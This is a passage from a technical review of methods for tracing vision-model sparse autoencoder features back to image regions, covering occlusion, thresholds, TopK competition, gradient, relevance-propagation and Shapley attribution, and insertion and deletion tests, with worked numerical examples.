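Sharma blurred regions instead of filling them with a constant colour because blurring removes local detail without adding sharp artificial edges. But it leaves a region's average colour largely intact, so blurring a yellow flower might leave a feature for yellow active even though it would suppress a feature for the outline of the petals. Grey fill would remove the yellow but add a hard-edged square, which could activate other features. Sharma acknowledges that blurring may produce unusual images or disturb nearby evidence, but did not compare it with other fills. Running the test with both blur and grey is a simple precaution,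 since a drop in activation under both is a safer finding than a drop under only one.

### Thresholds

The L0 score treats an activation of 0.001 as equal to one of 6 because both are non-zero. Many researchers therefore count a feature as active only above some threshold. The choice of threshold can put any of the three regions in the worked example first:

| A feature counts as active above | A | B | C |
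|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, features 3 to 5 never count as active, so B's score falls to zero. With a threshold of 4, only feature 1 counts as active in the full image, and only removing A takes it below the threshold.

A single threshold for all features has another problem, which *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) describes for language models. Features vary widely in their maximum activation, so one feature might never exceed a threshold that another exceeds almost all the time. In that study, a feature counts as active when it reaches at least 20% of its own maximum over the dataset. If feature 2 can reach 20 and feature 4 only 1, feature 2 would be inactive at 3 while feature 4 would be active at 0.3. This makes features easier to compare, but the 20% cut-off is still a choice, so a map should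 be checked at more than one cut-off.

### Competition between features in a TopK SAE

Hiding part of an image can switch off a TopK feature even when the evidence for that feature is intact (see the first section). TopK selects features by their encoder scores $p_k$, which the encoder computes before any are set to zero.

Suppose the SAE keeps the two features with the highest encoder scores, and three features have scores of 5, 4 and 3.9. The code is (5, 4, 0). Removing a region raises the third encoder score to 4.1 and leaves the others unchanged, so the code becomes (5, 0, 4.1). The second feature's activation drops to 0, although its encoder score is still 4. A change of 0.2 in one encoder score therefore produces an L0 score of 2, an L1 score of 8.1 and a cosine score of about 0.40.

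Conversely, if removing a region weakens a strong feature, another feature can take its place and jump from zero to a high activation. The region then appears to have suppressed the new feature, although it only strengthened the one that was replaced.

Evidence from language models suggests that such switches are common. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reworded texts without changing their meaning and checked which features stayed active. Among the active features closest to the cut-off, 94.1% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Keeping more features made narrow gaps at the cut-off more common. The last feature kept and the first one rejected differed by less than 0.01 in 10% of cases when 32 features were kept, and in 54% when 128 were kept.

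Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, set one feature to zero and observed how the SAE at the next layer responded. The set of selected features changed in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs. When the set changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the code on average. In a ReLU SAE, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5%, because a ReLU activation shrinks gradually to zero instead of jumping.

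Neither study removed image regions, so the rates for vision models could differ. But the selection rule is the same, and covering part of an image could easily disturb a token more than changing the wording or removing one feature.

Recording the encoder score $p_k$ along with the activation helps explain why the activation fell. If both fall, the feature has lost evidence, but if the activation falls to zero while the score stays the same, a competing feature has displaced it. Li also defines a feature's margin as how far its score must move for the feature to enter or leave the selection. A very small margin on the full image is a reason for caution even before any region is removed.

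### Comparing a crop with the whole image

Another approach is to cut out a region, enlarge it to the model's input size and compare its code with the code of the whole image. If the crop activates the feature strongly, the region appears sufficient to activate it. Cropping needs no fill, but besides removing the surroundings, it enlarges the object, moves its parts to new positions and spreads it over many more patches.

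The last change can distort the target activation. Suppose a flower covers 10 of 196 patches and a feature activates at 8 on each of them and 0 elsewhere. Its mean activation over the image is 0.41. In a crop where the flower covers 150 patches, the mean rises to 6.1 even if the activation on each flower patch is still 8. The maximum is 8 in both images. Comparing the codes patch by patch doesn't work either, because a patch in the crop no longer corresponds to the patch at the same position in the original.

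Comparing the two codes by cosine similarity also brings in the problems shown in the worked example. A crop that reproduced only features 3 and 4, both exactly, would have the code (0, 0, 0.4, 0.3, 0). It would contain everything needed to activate feature 3 at its full strength, but its cosine similarity to the full code would be only 0.07. A crop that reproduced all four active features at 1% of their strength would have a similarity of 1.

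A low activation in a crop is also hard to interpret. Han and colleagues describe a "roaring face" feature that activates only when eyes and a nose appear with an open mouth. A tight crop of the mouth would presumably fail to activate it, although the mouth may help drive the feature in the full image. With a TopK SAE, cropping out the rest of the scene may also let in features that ranked too low to enter the code for the full image.

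### Comparing a feature's direction with a patch token

Cosine similarity can also compare a feature's direction $w_k$ with a patch token $h$. This removes nothing from the image, so at best it shows where the feature is present, as an activation map does. It can also differ from the activation map, because the encoder score depends on the token's length and on a bias:

$$p_k = \lVert u_k\rVert\,\lVert h - b_{\mathrm{dec}}\rVert\cos\theta + b_{\mathrm{enc},k},$$

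where $\theta$ is the angle between the encoder row $u_k$ and the centred token.

Suppose an encoder row has length 1 and points in the same direction as $w_k$, the decoder bias is zero and the encoder bias is −16. One token has a length of 50 and a cosine of 0.3 with the feature, so its score is 15 − 16 = −1 and the feature stays off. A second token has a length of 200 and a cosine of 0.1, so its score is 20 − 16 = 4 and the feature fires. A cosine map would rank the first token higher, even though the feature fires only on the second.

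The high-norm background tokens in the previous section are examples of such long tokens. Joseph and colleagues link them to the large variation in L0 across patch tokens. One possible reason is that, in the formula, a longer token scales up every feature's dot product while the biases stay fixed, so more features can rise above zero.

Overlap between features is a further complication. If the decoder directions have length 1, and we ignore the decoder bias and the reconstruction error, then

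$$w_k\cdot h = z_k + \sum_{j\neq k} z_j\,(w_k\cdot w_j).$$

A token can therefore align with feature $k$ even when $z_k$ is zero, because other active features point in similar directions. PatchSAE has 64 times as many features as its tokens have dimensions, so the feature directions can't all be perpendicular.

### Which question each measure can answer

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How much does this feature's activation depend on the region, given the rest of the image? | Signed drop in the feature's activation |
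| Does removing the region switch this feature on or off? | On/off change at a stated threshold |
| How many features does the region switch on or off? | L0 score |
| How much activation changes across the whole code? | L1 score |
| Does the region change the balance among the strongest features? | Cosine score |
| Can an enlarged view of the region activate the feature without its surroundings? | The feature's activation in a crop |
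| How closely does a token align with the feature's direction? | Cosine between direction and token |

The signed drop is the right measure for mapping what drives one feature. It requires no extra runs, because the codes used for the L0, L1 and cosine scores already contain the feature's activation before and after each removal.

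## How do gradient, relevance and Shapley methods trace a feature back to the image?

Removing regions one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each region, but a backward pass can score all regions at once. Training uses a backward pass to compute how each weight affects the loss. To explain a feature, researchers start the pass at the feature's activation instead of the loss and continue it back through the layers to the image.

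The target here is the activation of feature $k$ at one stated token $t$,

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(p_k(x)\big), \qquad p_k(x) = u_k\cdot\big(h_t(x) - b_{\mathrm{dec}}\big) + b_{\mathrm{enc},k},$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the token that the model computes from image $x$. The number $p_k$, which the previous section called the encoder score, is the feature's pre-activation. Gradient maps and their relatives come from work on class scores, as Sharma outlines, and explaining a feature only requires a different starting number.

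### Plain gradients

The gradient $\partial a/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the activation changes as pixel value $x_i$ changes slightly. If $x'$ is the fill image, a region's score is

$$G(R) = \sum_{i\in R} (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i},$$

which is a straight-line estimate of the signed drop in activation from removing $R$. One forward pass and one backward pass give this estimate for every region. It assumes that the activation keeps changing at the same rate all the way from the real pixels to the fill. If the activation is 4 and a region scores 10, that assumption has failed, because ReLU doesn't let the activation fall below 0.

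Many gradient maps leave out the factor $x_i - x'_i$ and show only the size of the gradient in each patch. They need no fill or baseline, but they show where a small change would affect the activation most, which may not be where most of it comes from.

Two formulas reproduce the two-region example from the first section. Let A and B run from 0 (fill) to 1 (fully visible). A feature that requires both regions could have the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(10A + 10B - 10)$, and a feature that needs only one of them could have $\min(10,\, 10A + 10B)$. On the full image, the gradient for each region is 10 if the feature requires both and 0 if either is enough. These gradients equal the drop in activation from removing one region, so the gradient map shares the removal map's weakness of being blank when either region is enough.

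A gradient map can also be blank for a feature that depends on a single region. Suppose the activation reaches 10 when the region is half visible and then stays there. The gradient on the full image is zero, although removing the region would lower the activation to 0. This could happen in a transformer because an attention weight can't exceed 1, so further evidence may stop changing the activation. Under the sensitivity principle described in *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), an input should get a non-zero score if it differs from the baseline and this difference changes the output.

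### Integrated Gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients to satisfy that principle. The method collects gradients along a path from a baseline image $x'$, often black, to the real image. The steps are to blend the two images in increasing proportions, compute the gradient at each blend, average the gradients and multiply by the difference between the images:

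$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial a\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the two-region example, the blends raise A and B together from 0 to 1. If the feature requires both regions, each region's gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and 10 for the second half. If either region is enough, the gradient is 10 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 5 in both cases, so each region scores 5.

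The scores add up to $a(x) - a(x')$, a property that *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls completeness. Users can easily check the arithmetic by comparing the sum with that difference, since a large gap means the path has too few steps. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), the method's inventors found that 20 to 300 steps approximated the integral to within 5%. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass.

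*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* also calls the choice of baseline an open question, and for SAE features this choice can determine the result. With a black baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so a dog's black coat would get zero attribution even for a feature that detects it. A grey baseline causes the same problem for grey objects. As with any fill, the feature may also fire on the baseline, and the scores then add up only to the difference between its activation on the image and its activation on the baseline.

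The theoretical support for Integrated Gradients is narrower than its reputation may suggest. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later work found counterexamples to the original claims that only this method satisfies its axioms. They then prove uniqueness from other sets of axioms, within a class of methods that use a baseline. Such proofs establish how to divide the credit once someone has chosen a baseline, but not whether the choice was sensible, for example whether a black baseline suits an image of a black dog.

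### Relevance propagation through attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the activation as a stock of "relevance" and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, down to the image. The rules aim to conserve the total. For a linear layer with inputs $x_i$ and weights $W_{ij}$, the usual rule gives each input a share in proportion to what it added:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{s_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(s_j)}\,R_j, \qquad s_j = \sum_{i} x_i W_{ij},$$

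where the small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. At an activation function such as ReLU, relevance passes through unchanged, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains.

Attention needs extra rules because it multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the image. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) supplies these rules. In the earlier example, a feature fires on a floor token, where the token's own content adds −2 and the pill patch adds 6. The linear rule gives −2 to the floor token and 6 to the contribution from the pills. AttnLRP then splits that 6 equally, with 3 for the pill patch's value and 3 for the attention weight. The attention weight's share continues through the softmax to the floor token's query and the pill patch's key. So the pills get most of the credit, and the floor token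 gets some through its query.

AttnLRP needs no baseline image, but it has an implicit reference point of zero, since in a purely linear network each input's relevance equals the change in output from setting that input to zero. According to *AttnLRP*, the method takes about as much compute as a single backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) shows that this is because the whole procedure amounts to multiplying the input by a gradient with modified rules at certain layers.

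The equal split is a convention, and its effects can be arbitrary. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the product of 2, 3 and 4. The three inputs get relevances of 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4). Both networks output 24, and setting any input to zero lowers the output by 24 in each. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero would give each input 8 with either grouping.

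Standard attention has a softmax between its two multiplications, which prevents this regrouping, and a given model always produces the same map. But the example shows that the numbers depend partly on how the computation is written.

You and colleagues also question the softmax rule, whose straight-line approximation can miss a large effect from removing one input when a token's attention is nearly uniform. They compared AttnLRP with an older variant, CP-LRP, which treats attention weights as constants and would send all 6 units to the pill patch's value. In tests of the language model BERT on film reviews, CP-LRP matched the effect of removing inputs one at a time more closely than AttnLRP did. Treating the weights as constants helped most in the middle and late layers, where researchers usually train vision SAEs.

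This evidence comes from text classification, so it doesn't settle which variant is better for image features. CP-LRP also misses effects that occur only through changes in attention. If a frowning face affected a feature only by making the floor token attend to the pills, CP-LRP would assign the face no relevance.

LRP can refer to different methods. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods* points out that early versions for transformers applied the rules only inside attention and left out the layers that process each token separately.

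### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the players are $m$ image regions and the payoff is the activation. Start from an image of fill, reveal the regions in some order, and credit each region with the change it causes when it appears. A region's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders. In the notation of *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), slightly adapted,

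$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{m!}\sum_{r}\Big[a\big(B_j^r\cup\{j\}\big) - a\big(B_j^r\big)\Big],$$

where $B_j^r$ is the set of regions that come before $j$ in order $r$, and $a(S)$ is the activation with only the regions in $S$ visible.

With two regions there are only two orders:

| Order of revealing | Requires both: credit to A | Requires both: credit to B | Either will do: credit to A | Either will do: credit to B |
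|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B, then A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The Shapley values are 5 and 5 whether the feature needs both regions or only one of them, even though removing A lowers the activation by 10 in the first case and by nothing in the second. Integrated Gradients also gave 5 and 5, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that the method doesn't address interactions between inputs. An even split is a reasonable way to share credit, but it doesn't show what would happen if one region were removed.

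The activations behind the averages do contain that information. The interaction

$$a(\{A,B\}) - a(\{A\}) - a(\{B\}) + a(\varnothing)$$

is +10 if the feature requires both regions, −10 if either will do, and 0 if their contributions simply add. Computing it for the two highest-scoring regions takes four runs, with fill in place of all other regions each time, and would make a useful addition to any Shapley map.

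Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can divide the same total differently. Suppose the target is the feature's maximum activation over tokens, and two flowers activate the feature at 10 and 9.9 on their own patches. Both methods give scores that add up to 10. The Shapley values are 5.05 and 4.95, but Integrated Gradients gives 10 to the stronger flower and 0 to the other, because the stronger flower determines the maximum at every blend of the baseline and the image.

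Exact Shapley values require the activation for every possible set of visible regions, as *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) explains. That takes 1,024 runs for ten large regions and about $10^{59}$ for 196 patches. KernelSHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), estimates the values from a sample of these sets. It hides random sets of regions, records the activation each time, and fits a linear model that predicts the activation from the set of visible regions, using each region's coefficient as its score.

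The weights in this regression make the coefficients approximate Shapley values. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) gives the weight for an image with $s$ of $m$ regions visible as proportional to

$$\frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{s}\,s\,(m-s)} .$$

For 196 patches, the images with exactly one visible patch have a combined weight of 1, while those with 98 visible patches have a combined weight of only 0.02. The result therefore depends heavily on images that are nearly complete or nearly all fill. A vision model will rarely have seen anything like a single patch on a grey background, so the choice of fill matters even more than when only one region is removed.

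KernelSHAP also usually assumes that regions are independent, so that it can fill in one region regardless of what is visible around it. This assumption fails for neighbouring patches of a bird's wing, for example.

It uses only forward passes, so one set of runs covers every feature in the dictionary, as with occlusion, which is a practical advantage for SAE work. The table shows the computation needed to explain the roughly 149 features active at an average PatchSAE token, with 100 steps and 2,000 samples as illustrative choices.

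| Method | Baseline | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | None for the gradient alone | 1 | 149 |
| AttnLRP | Zero, implicitly | 1 | 149 |
| Integrated Gradients, 100 steps | A chosen image | 100 | 14,900 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | A chosen fill | 2,000 | 0 |

For a single feature, KernelSHAP would be the most expensive of the four. For all 149, it needs far fewer passes than Integrated Gradients.

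### From an SAE feature to an effective receptive field

Han and colleagues put these methods to work on SAE features in a pipeline called CaFE, for Causal Feature Explanation. They take one feature's activation at one token, usually the token where it peaks. They pass relevance back through the SAE's encoder to the token and then, with AttnLRP, through the transformer's layers to the input patches. The scores over all patches form the feature's "effective receptive field" on that image:

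$$\mathrm{ERF}_k(I) = \{(p,\, A(p \mid z_k, I)) : p \in I\},$$

where $A(p \mid z_k, I)$ is the attribution of patch $p$. The definition accepts any attribution method, and Han and colleagues also tried plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP. They preferred AttnLRP because it scored best in their insertion tests.

The term "effective receptive field" comes from work on convolutional networks, where it means the part of the input that most influences a unit. This region is usually much smaller than the area that could influence the unit in principle. In a transformer, the whole image can influence any token after one layer, so only a map for the particular image is informative. Kim and colleagues therefore add "instance-specific" to the name.

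Their 2026 extension applies the maps to class-token features and to more models. For convolutional networks, they replace AttnLRP with their own method, which divides a whole vector among the vectors that formed it. If $\hat v_i$ is the part of vector $v$ that came from position $i$, that position's share is $\hat v_i\cdot v / \lVert v\rVert^2$. The shares add up to 1 because the parts add up to $v$.

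AttnLRP gives every token one score per channel. To make a heatmap, Kim and colleagues combine each token's scores into a single number by taking the length of the score vector. Because lengths are never negative, the heatmap can't distinguish regions that support a feature from regions that suppress it. The patch scores also no longer add up to the activation. For example, a patch with channel scores of 3 and −3 adds nothing to the activation overall, but its score vector has a length of about 4.2, so the patch would look important.

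The two papers describe very similar maps in different words. In 2025, Han and colleagues defined the effective receptive field as "the set of input patches that causally drive the token's activation". In 2026, Kim and colleagues called it "attributional evidence", and the acronym, now CAFE, stands for Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation. They didn't drop the causal wording entirely, and still wrote of pixels that "actually" drive a feature.

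The later wording is more accurate. A causal claim about a region is about what the activation would be if the region were different, but a backward pass never changes the image. AttnLRP uses a set of rules to divide up an activation that has already occurred. In the two-region example, a map could fairly assign 5 to region A even though removing A would change nothing, so it would be wrong to read that 5 as a causal effect. As future work, Kim and colleagues suggest adding interventions to strengthen their attributions.

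### Features that are off

All four methods can fail to explain why a feature did not fire. When the pre-activation is below zero, ReLU's slope is zero, so the gradient is zero at every pixel. AttnLRP starts with a relevance of zero, so it has none to distribute to the pixels. The map is blank whether the pre-activation is just below zero or far below it.

Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP use images besides the original, which sometimes helps. Suppose region A supports a feature and region B suppresses it, with the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(10A - 12B)$. The feature is off on the full image, where $A = B = 1$. The Shapley values are 5 for A and −5 for B, because revealing A first turns the feature on and revealing B then turns it off. Integrated Gradients gives both regions 0, because A and B increase together and the feature stays off along the whole path.

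Explaining the pre-activation instead avoids the problem. Its gradients here are 10 and −12, so B correctly outweighs A. When a feature is active, the plain gradients of its activation and pre-activation are identical, but Integrated Gradients can still differ. For the feature that requires both regions, the pre-activation rises from −10 on the baseline to 10 on the full image, so each region scores 10 instead of 5. The extra credit is for evidence that brought the feature up to its threshold. Either target is defensible, but their scores aren't comparable, so each map needs a label identifying its target.

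AttnLRP implementations also have to choose how to treat the bias. Suppose the inputs to the encoder contribute 20 in total and the bias subtracts 16, leaving an activation of 4. An implementation can scale the inputs' shares down to a total of 4, or keep the total at 20 and assign −16 to the bias. The rule as You and colleagues write it has no bias term. Han and colleagues' SAE has no separate encoder bias, but it subtracts $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ from each token, which has the same effect.

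TopK SAEs add a difficulty that changing the target doesn't fix. A selected feature's gradient passes only through its own pre-activation, so it misses how other features affect whether that feature is selected. In the TopK example from the previous section, removing a region raised another feature's pre-activation from 3.9 to 4.1, which cut the selected feature's activation from 4 to 0. The selected feature's own pre-activation didn't change, so a gradient map would give that region zero attribution.

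### Class-token features

A class-token feature has no activation map, but each of these methods can start from it, because the class token in a late layer depends on the image. Accounting for all the relevance is harder, because some of it goes to the class token's starting vector, which is identical for every image, and some to position embeddings, and neither is image content. If a map leaves out the class token's share, a reader can't tell whether the patches received 90% of the relevance or 30%. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem when applied to pixels, since only the pixels differ between the baseline and the image.

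Gu and colleagues trace class-token features back by one layer instead of all the way. They train one SAE on class tokens from the last layer and another on patch tokens from the layer before. For a class-token feature, they compute the gradient $g_p$ of its activation at each patch token and keep the smallest set of patches $\mathcal{P}$ that holds at least 80% of the total gradient length. They then score each patch feature $k$ by

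$$\sigma_k = \sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}} \big| z_{p,k}\; g_p\cdot w_k \big| ,$$

which is large if the feature is active and the class-token feature is sensitive to its direction. The absolute value keeps contributions of +1 at one patch and −1 at another from cancelling out, so $\sigma_k$ measures involvement, not net support.

The result describes a class-token feature as a short list of patch features, which may be more informative than a heatmap. Gu and colleagues also test it by moving the selected patch tokens along the combined directions of the top patch features. They report that the class-token feature responds more consistently than when they follow the raw gradient. But they intervene on tokens near the top of the network, so they identify the positions of those tokens, and the image evidence could lie elsewhere.

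### Grad-FAM

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, adapts Grad-CAM, a popular method for explaining class scores, to SAE features. The adaptation, Grad-FAM, takes the grid of activations $F^c$ for each channel $c$ of a chosen layer, averages the feature's gradient over the grid's $P$ positions, and uses the averages to weight the channels:

$$\beta_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial F^c_{ij}}, \qquad L = \Big|\sum_c \beta_c F^c\Big| ,$$

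where $\phi$ is the feature's activation and $L$ is the heatmap. It takes one forward and one backward pass and needs no baseline. Flovik's SAE has no ReLU, so its features can be negative and the zero-gradient problem doesn't arise. The absolute value in $L$ treats both signs as important, which also means that a region lowering the feature looks just like one raising it.

Flovik uses Grad-FAM on a convolutional network, ResNet-18, and on a vision transformer. In ResNet-18, the SAE's input is the final grid averaged over all positions. If Grad-FAM uses that grid, the gradient is the same at every position, so the heatmap is the encoder's row for the feature applied at each position. This is an activation map, apart from the absolute value, the bias and a constant factor.

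In the transformer, the SAE reads the class token after the last layer, so Grad-FAM has to use patch tokens from an earlier point. It arranges them in a grid and weights their channels in the same way. Averaging the gradient across patches can now lose information. If a channel has the value 5 at two patches, with gradients of 1 and −1, the patches contribute 5 and −5, but the average gradient is zero and the channel disappears from the map. Grad-FAM also doesn't trace the feature back past the chosen layer, so the map shows the positions of that layer's tokens. If a floor token at that layer held the information about the pills, the map would mark the floor.

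Flovik's evidence for the maps is a handful of pictures. On a photograph of a golf ball, the maps for four features mark the ball, its surface texture and parts of the club. On a picture of a church and a golf ball, the maps for different features mark each object. *SALVE* also includes measurements, for example that suppressing the "Church" feature reduces accuracy on churches to near zero. But those experiments edit the classifier's weights, so they test the feature's effect on classification and would give the same results if every heatmap were wrong.

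For the transformer, Flovik shows maps for two features, one highlighting a church and the other a springer spaniel, and considers them strong evidence that the features are meaningful and localised. But a method that highlighted the main object in every photograph, regardless of the feature, would produce equally convincing maps for these pictures.

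## Do insertion and deletion tests show that an attribution map is right?

A map that marks the main object in every photograph can look as convincing as one that explains a particular feature. Insertion and deletion tests are meant to distinguish the two. They add or remove patches in the order the map ranks them and record the target activation after each change. If the ranking is good, the activation should recover quickly as patches are added and fall quickly as they are removed.

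Researchers first used insertion and deletion tests on class scores, and the tests are now the main numerical evidence for attribution maps of SAE features. A good score shows that the map's ranking predicts how the feature's activation changes when patches are hidden in one particular way, with one fill, but it doesn't show that the map is right.

### From a ranking to a score

An insertion test has four steps:

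1. Rank the image's patches from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Run the model and the SAE on an image of fill and record the activation.
3. Put back the highest-ranked patch and record the activation again, at the same token.
4. Continue down the ranking until the whole image is visible.

The usual summary is the area under the resulting curve (AUC), as a share of the area the curve would have if the activation were at its full value throughout. Let $S_j$ be the $j$ highest-ranked of $N$ patches, and $a(S_j)$ the activation with only those patches visible. Then

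$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{N\,a(x)}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{a(S_{j-1}) + a(S_j)}{2}.$$

Suppose an image has four patches, a full activation of 10 and an activation of 0 on fill. Two maps rank the patches differently:

| Patches visible | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map's order | 0 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Second map's order | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 0.45 |

For the first map, the averages of neighbouring values are 3, 7.5, 9.5 and 10. Their mean is 7.5, or 0.75 of the full activation. The first map scores higher because its top patch, which is inserted first, restores most of the activation.

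A map's insertion or deletion AUC depends only on how it ranks the patches, so these tests can't show which of two maps divides the credit better if both rank the patches the same way. A map that scores four patches 4, 3, 2 and 1 gets the same AUC as one that scores them 100, 3, 2 and 1, although the second gives nearly all the credit to one patch.

A deletion test starts from the full image and replaces the highest-ranked patches with fill first, so a lower AUC is better. Because only the lower-ranked patches remain visible after each deletion, the deletion curve is the insertion curve for the reversed ranking, read backwards, if both tests use the same fill. Insertion tests whether the top patches are sufficient for the activation, while deletion tests whether the activation remains without them.

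If the patches' contributions are additive and the activation is 0 when every patch is replaced by the fill, the deletion AUC is exactly 1 minus the insertion AUC. Running both tests is then redundant, but it becomes useful when patches interact.

### Why one test is not enough

Suppose patches A and B contain the evidence for a feature and patches C and D are background. A good map ranks them A, B, C, D. A worse map misses B and ranks them A, C, D, B. The activation is again 10 on the full image and 0 when the whole image is replaced with fill.

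| | Requires both A and B | Either will do |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion AUC, good map | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| Insertion AUC, map that misses B | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Deletion AUC, good map | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Deletion AUC, map that misses B | 0.125 | 0.875 |

If the feature requires both patches, only insertion gives the worse map a worse score. With that map, the activation stays at 0 until B is inserted, while in deletion, removing A is enough to switch the feature off with either map. If either patch is enough to activate the feature, only deletion gives the worse map a worse score. B then keeps the feature active until the last step, while in insertion, A alone restores the full activation with either map.

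The table also shows that AUCs for different features aren't comparable. On the insertion test, a random order would average 0.29 if the feature requires both patches and 0.71 if either is enough. The best possible map for a feature that requires both gets only 0.625, which is lower than 0.71. An AUC of 0.7 therefore means little without the random-order AUC for the same feature and image.

Patches that suppress a feature also complicate these tests. Suppose three patches add 12, 7 and −9 to the feature's activation. Inserting them in that order gives activations of 12, 19 and 10, and an AUC of 1.2. A map that ranks patches by absolute contribution puts the suppressing patch second, which gives activations of 12, 3 and 10, and an AUC of 0.67.

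Kim and colleagues observed curves of this kind in a related test on 100 ImageNet images. They inserted and deleted concepts in one layer of the convolutional network ResNet50 and measured the effect on a concept in a later layer. Some insertion curves rose above the value for the full set of concepts, then returned to it once the concepts with negative contributions were inserted. A score can therefore exceed 1, which shows that the map has separated support from suppression. The AttnLRP heatmaps in the same paper use the length of each token's score vector, which has no sign, so an insertion test that ranked patches by those lengths would not separate the two.

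### The insertion test on CLIP features

Han and colleagues ran the insertion test that bears most directly on SAE features. They used the same CLIP ViT-L/14 SAEs as in their hand count, each trained on 500 million ImageNet patches. Starting from a blank image, they inserted patches in five orders and measured how quickly the feature's activation recovered. One order ranked patches by the feature's activation, as an activation map does. The other four used plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and AttnLRP.

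Across the layers, ranking by attribution restored the feature's activation faster than ranking by activation did, and AttnLRP did best. Han and colleagues report a modest gain for localised features, whose activation maps already mark roughly the right place. This is good evidence that attribution maps contain information that activation maps lack. If AttnLRP's heatmaps were merely attractive, ranking by them would not be expected to restore the activation sooner.

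The size of the advantage is much less clear. The text of the 2025 paper gives no AUC values, no number of images or features and no measure of spread. The 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues presents the same comparison but doesn't add them in its text or appendices. The 2025 paper reports that the attribution rankings "highly outperformed" activation ranking, while the 2026 paper says more cautiously that they "generally" did better, with Integrated Gradients close behind AttnLRP. Without the sample size and spread, readers can't judge whether AttnLRP's lead over Integrated Gradients would hold for other features.

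The abstract of the 2025 paper also claims more than its experiments show. It says the method is better at recovering or suppressing activations, but the experiments describe only insertion, which tests recovery. Testing suppression would require a deletion test. Insertion alone can give a perfect score to a map that misses duplicated evidence, as the example with patches A and B showed. The conclusion of the 2026 paper mentions only faster recovery.

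Insertion would, however, be the right test of whether the "Despair" feature requires the frowning face as well as the spilled pills. If both are necessary and the map ranks the face low, the activation should stay near zero until the face appears. If the pills alone restore the activation, the face isn't necessary. The published comparison averages over images and features, so it doesn't show whether this feature requires both.

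Activation ranking is also a weak baseline for the features that matter most here. Han and colleagues identified features as non-localised when their most active patches did not match their attribution maps, so activation ranking was likely to do badly on them. A class-token feature has no patch activations to rank. An attribution map that beats this baseline is better than an activation map but could still be wrong. Neither paper describes a comparison with a random patch order, which would show how much of the recovery happens regardless of which patches are revealed first.

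Han and colleagues used insertion scores both to choose AttnLRP and to evaluate it. The method that scores best of several on one sample tends to score a little lower on the next. Choosing the method on one set of features and reporting its score on another would remove this bias.

### Blurred aircraft and the classifier's output

Sharma's aircraft experiment resembles a single step of a deletion test. The fall in the feature's own activation, described earlier, shows that the peak region matters to the feature. Most of the other measurements concern the classifier:

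| Area blurred | Fall in probability of the correct class | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| One patch, feature's peak | 0.020 | 1.5% |
| One patch, random place | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 3 × 3 block, feature's peak | 0.321 | 22.0% |
| 3 × 3 block, random place | 0.060 | 4.5% |

These results show that the peak regions matter to the prediction, but they don't identify what activates a given feature, because blurring a region also changes every other feature that depends on that region.

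Blurring the larger block lowered the activation of a feature for airliner windows by 2.288, the largest fall among the eight features, but changed only 12% of predictions. The activation of a feature for flap track fairings, the pods under a wing that cover the flap mechanism, fell by 1.461, and 54% of predictions changed. Across the eight features, the rank correlation between the fall in activation and the share of changed predictions is about −0.24. Eight features are too few to conclude that the relationship is negative, but the results give no evidence that the classifier's output could be used in place of the feature's activation.

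Suppressing the features directly had far smaller effects than blurring and changed no predictions. Setting a feature to zero only at its peak position lowered the score for the correct class by 0.007 on average. The largest effect of suppressing a feature at every position was 0.237, for a feature that responds to wing and engine regions of the Boeing 747. Blurring the larger block around that feature's peaks lowered the score by 4.629. Sharma notes that suppressing one feature at a time may understate the importance of a concept that several features share.

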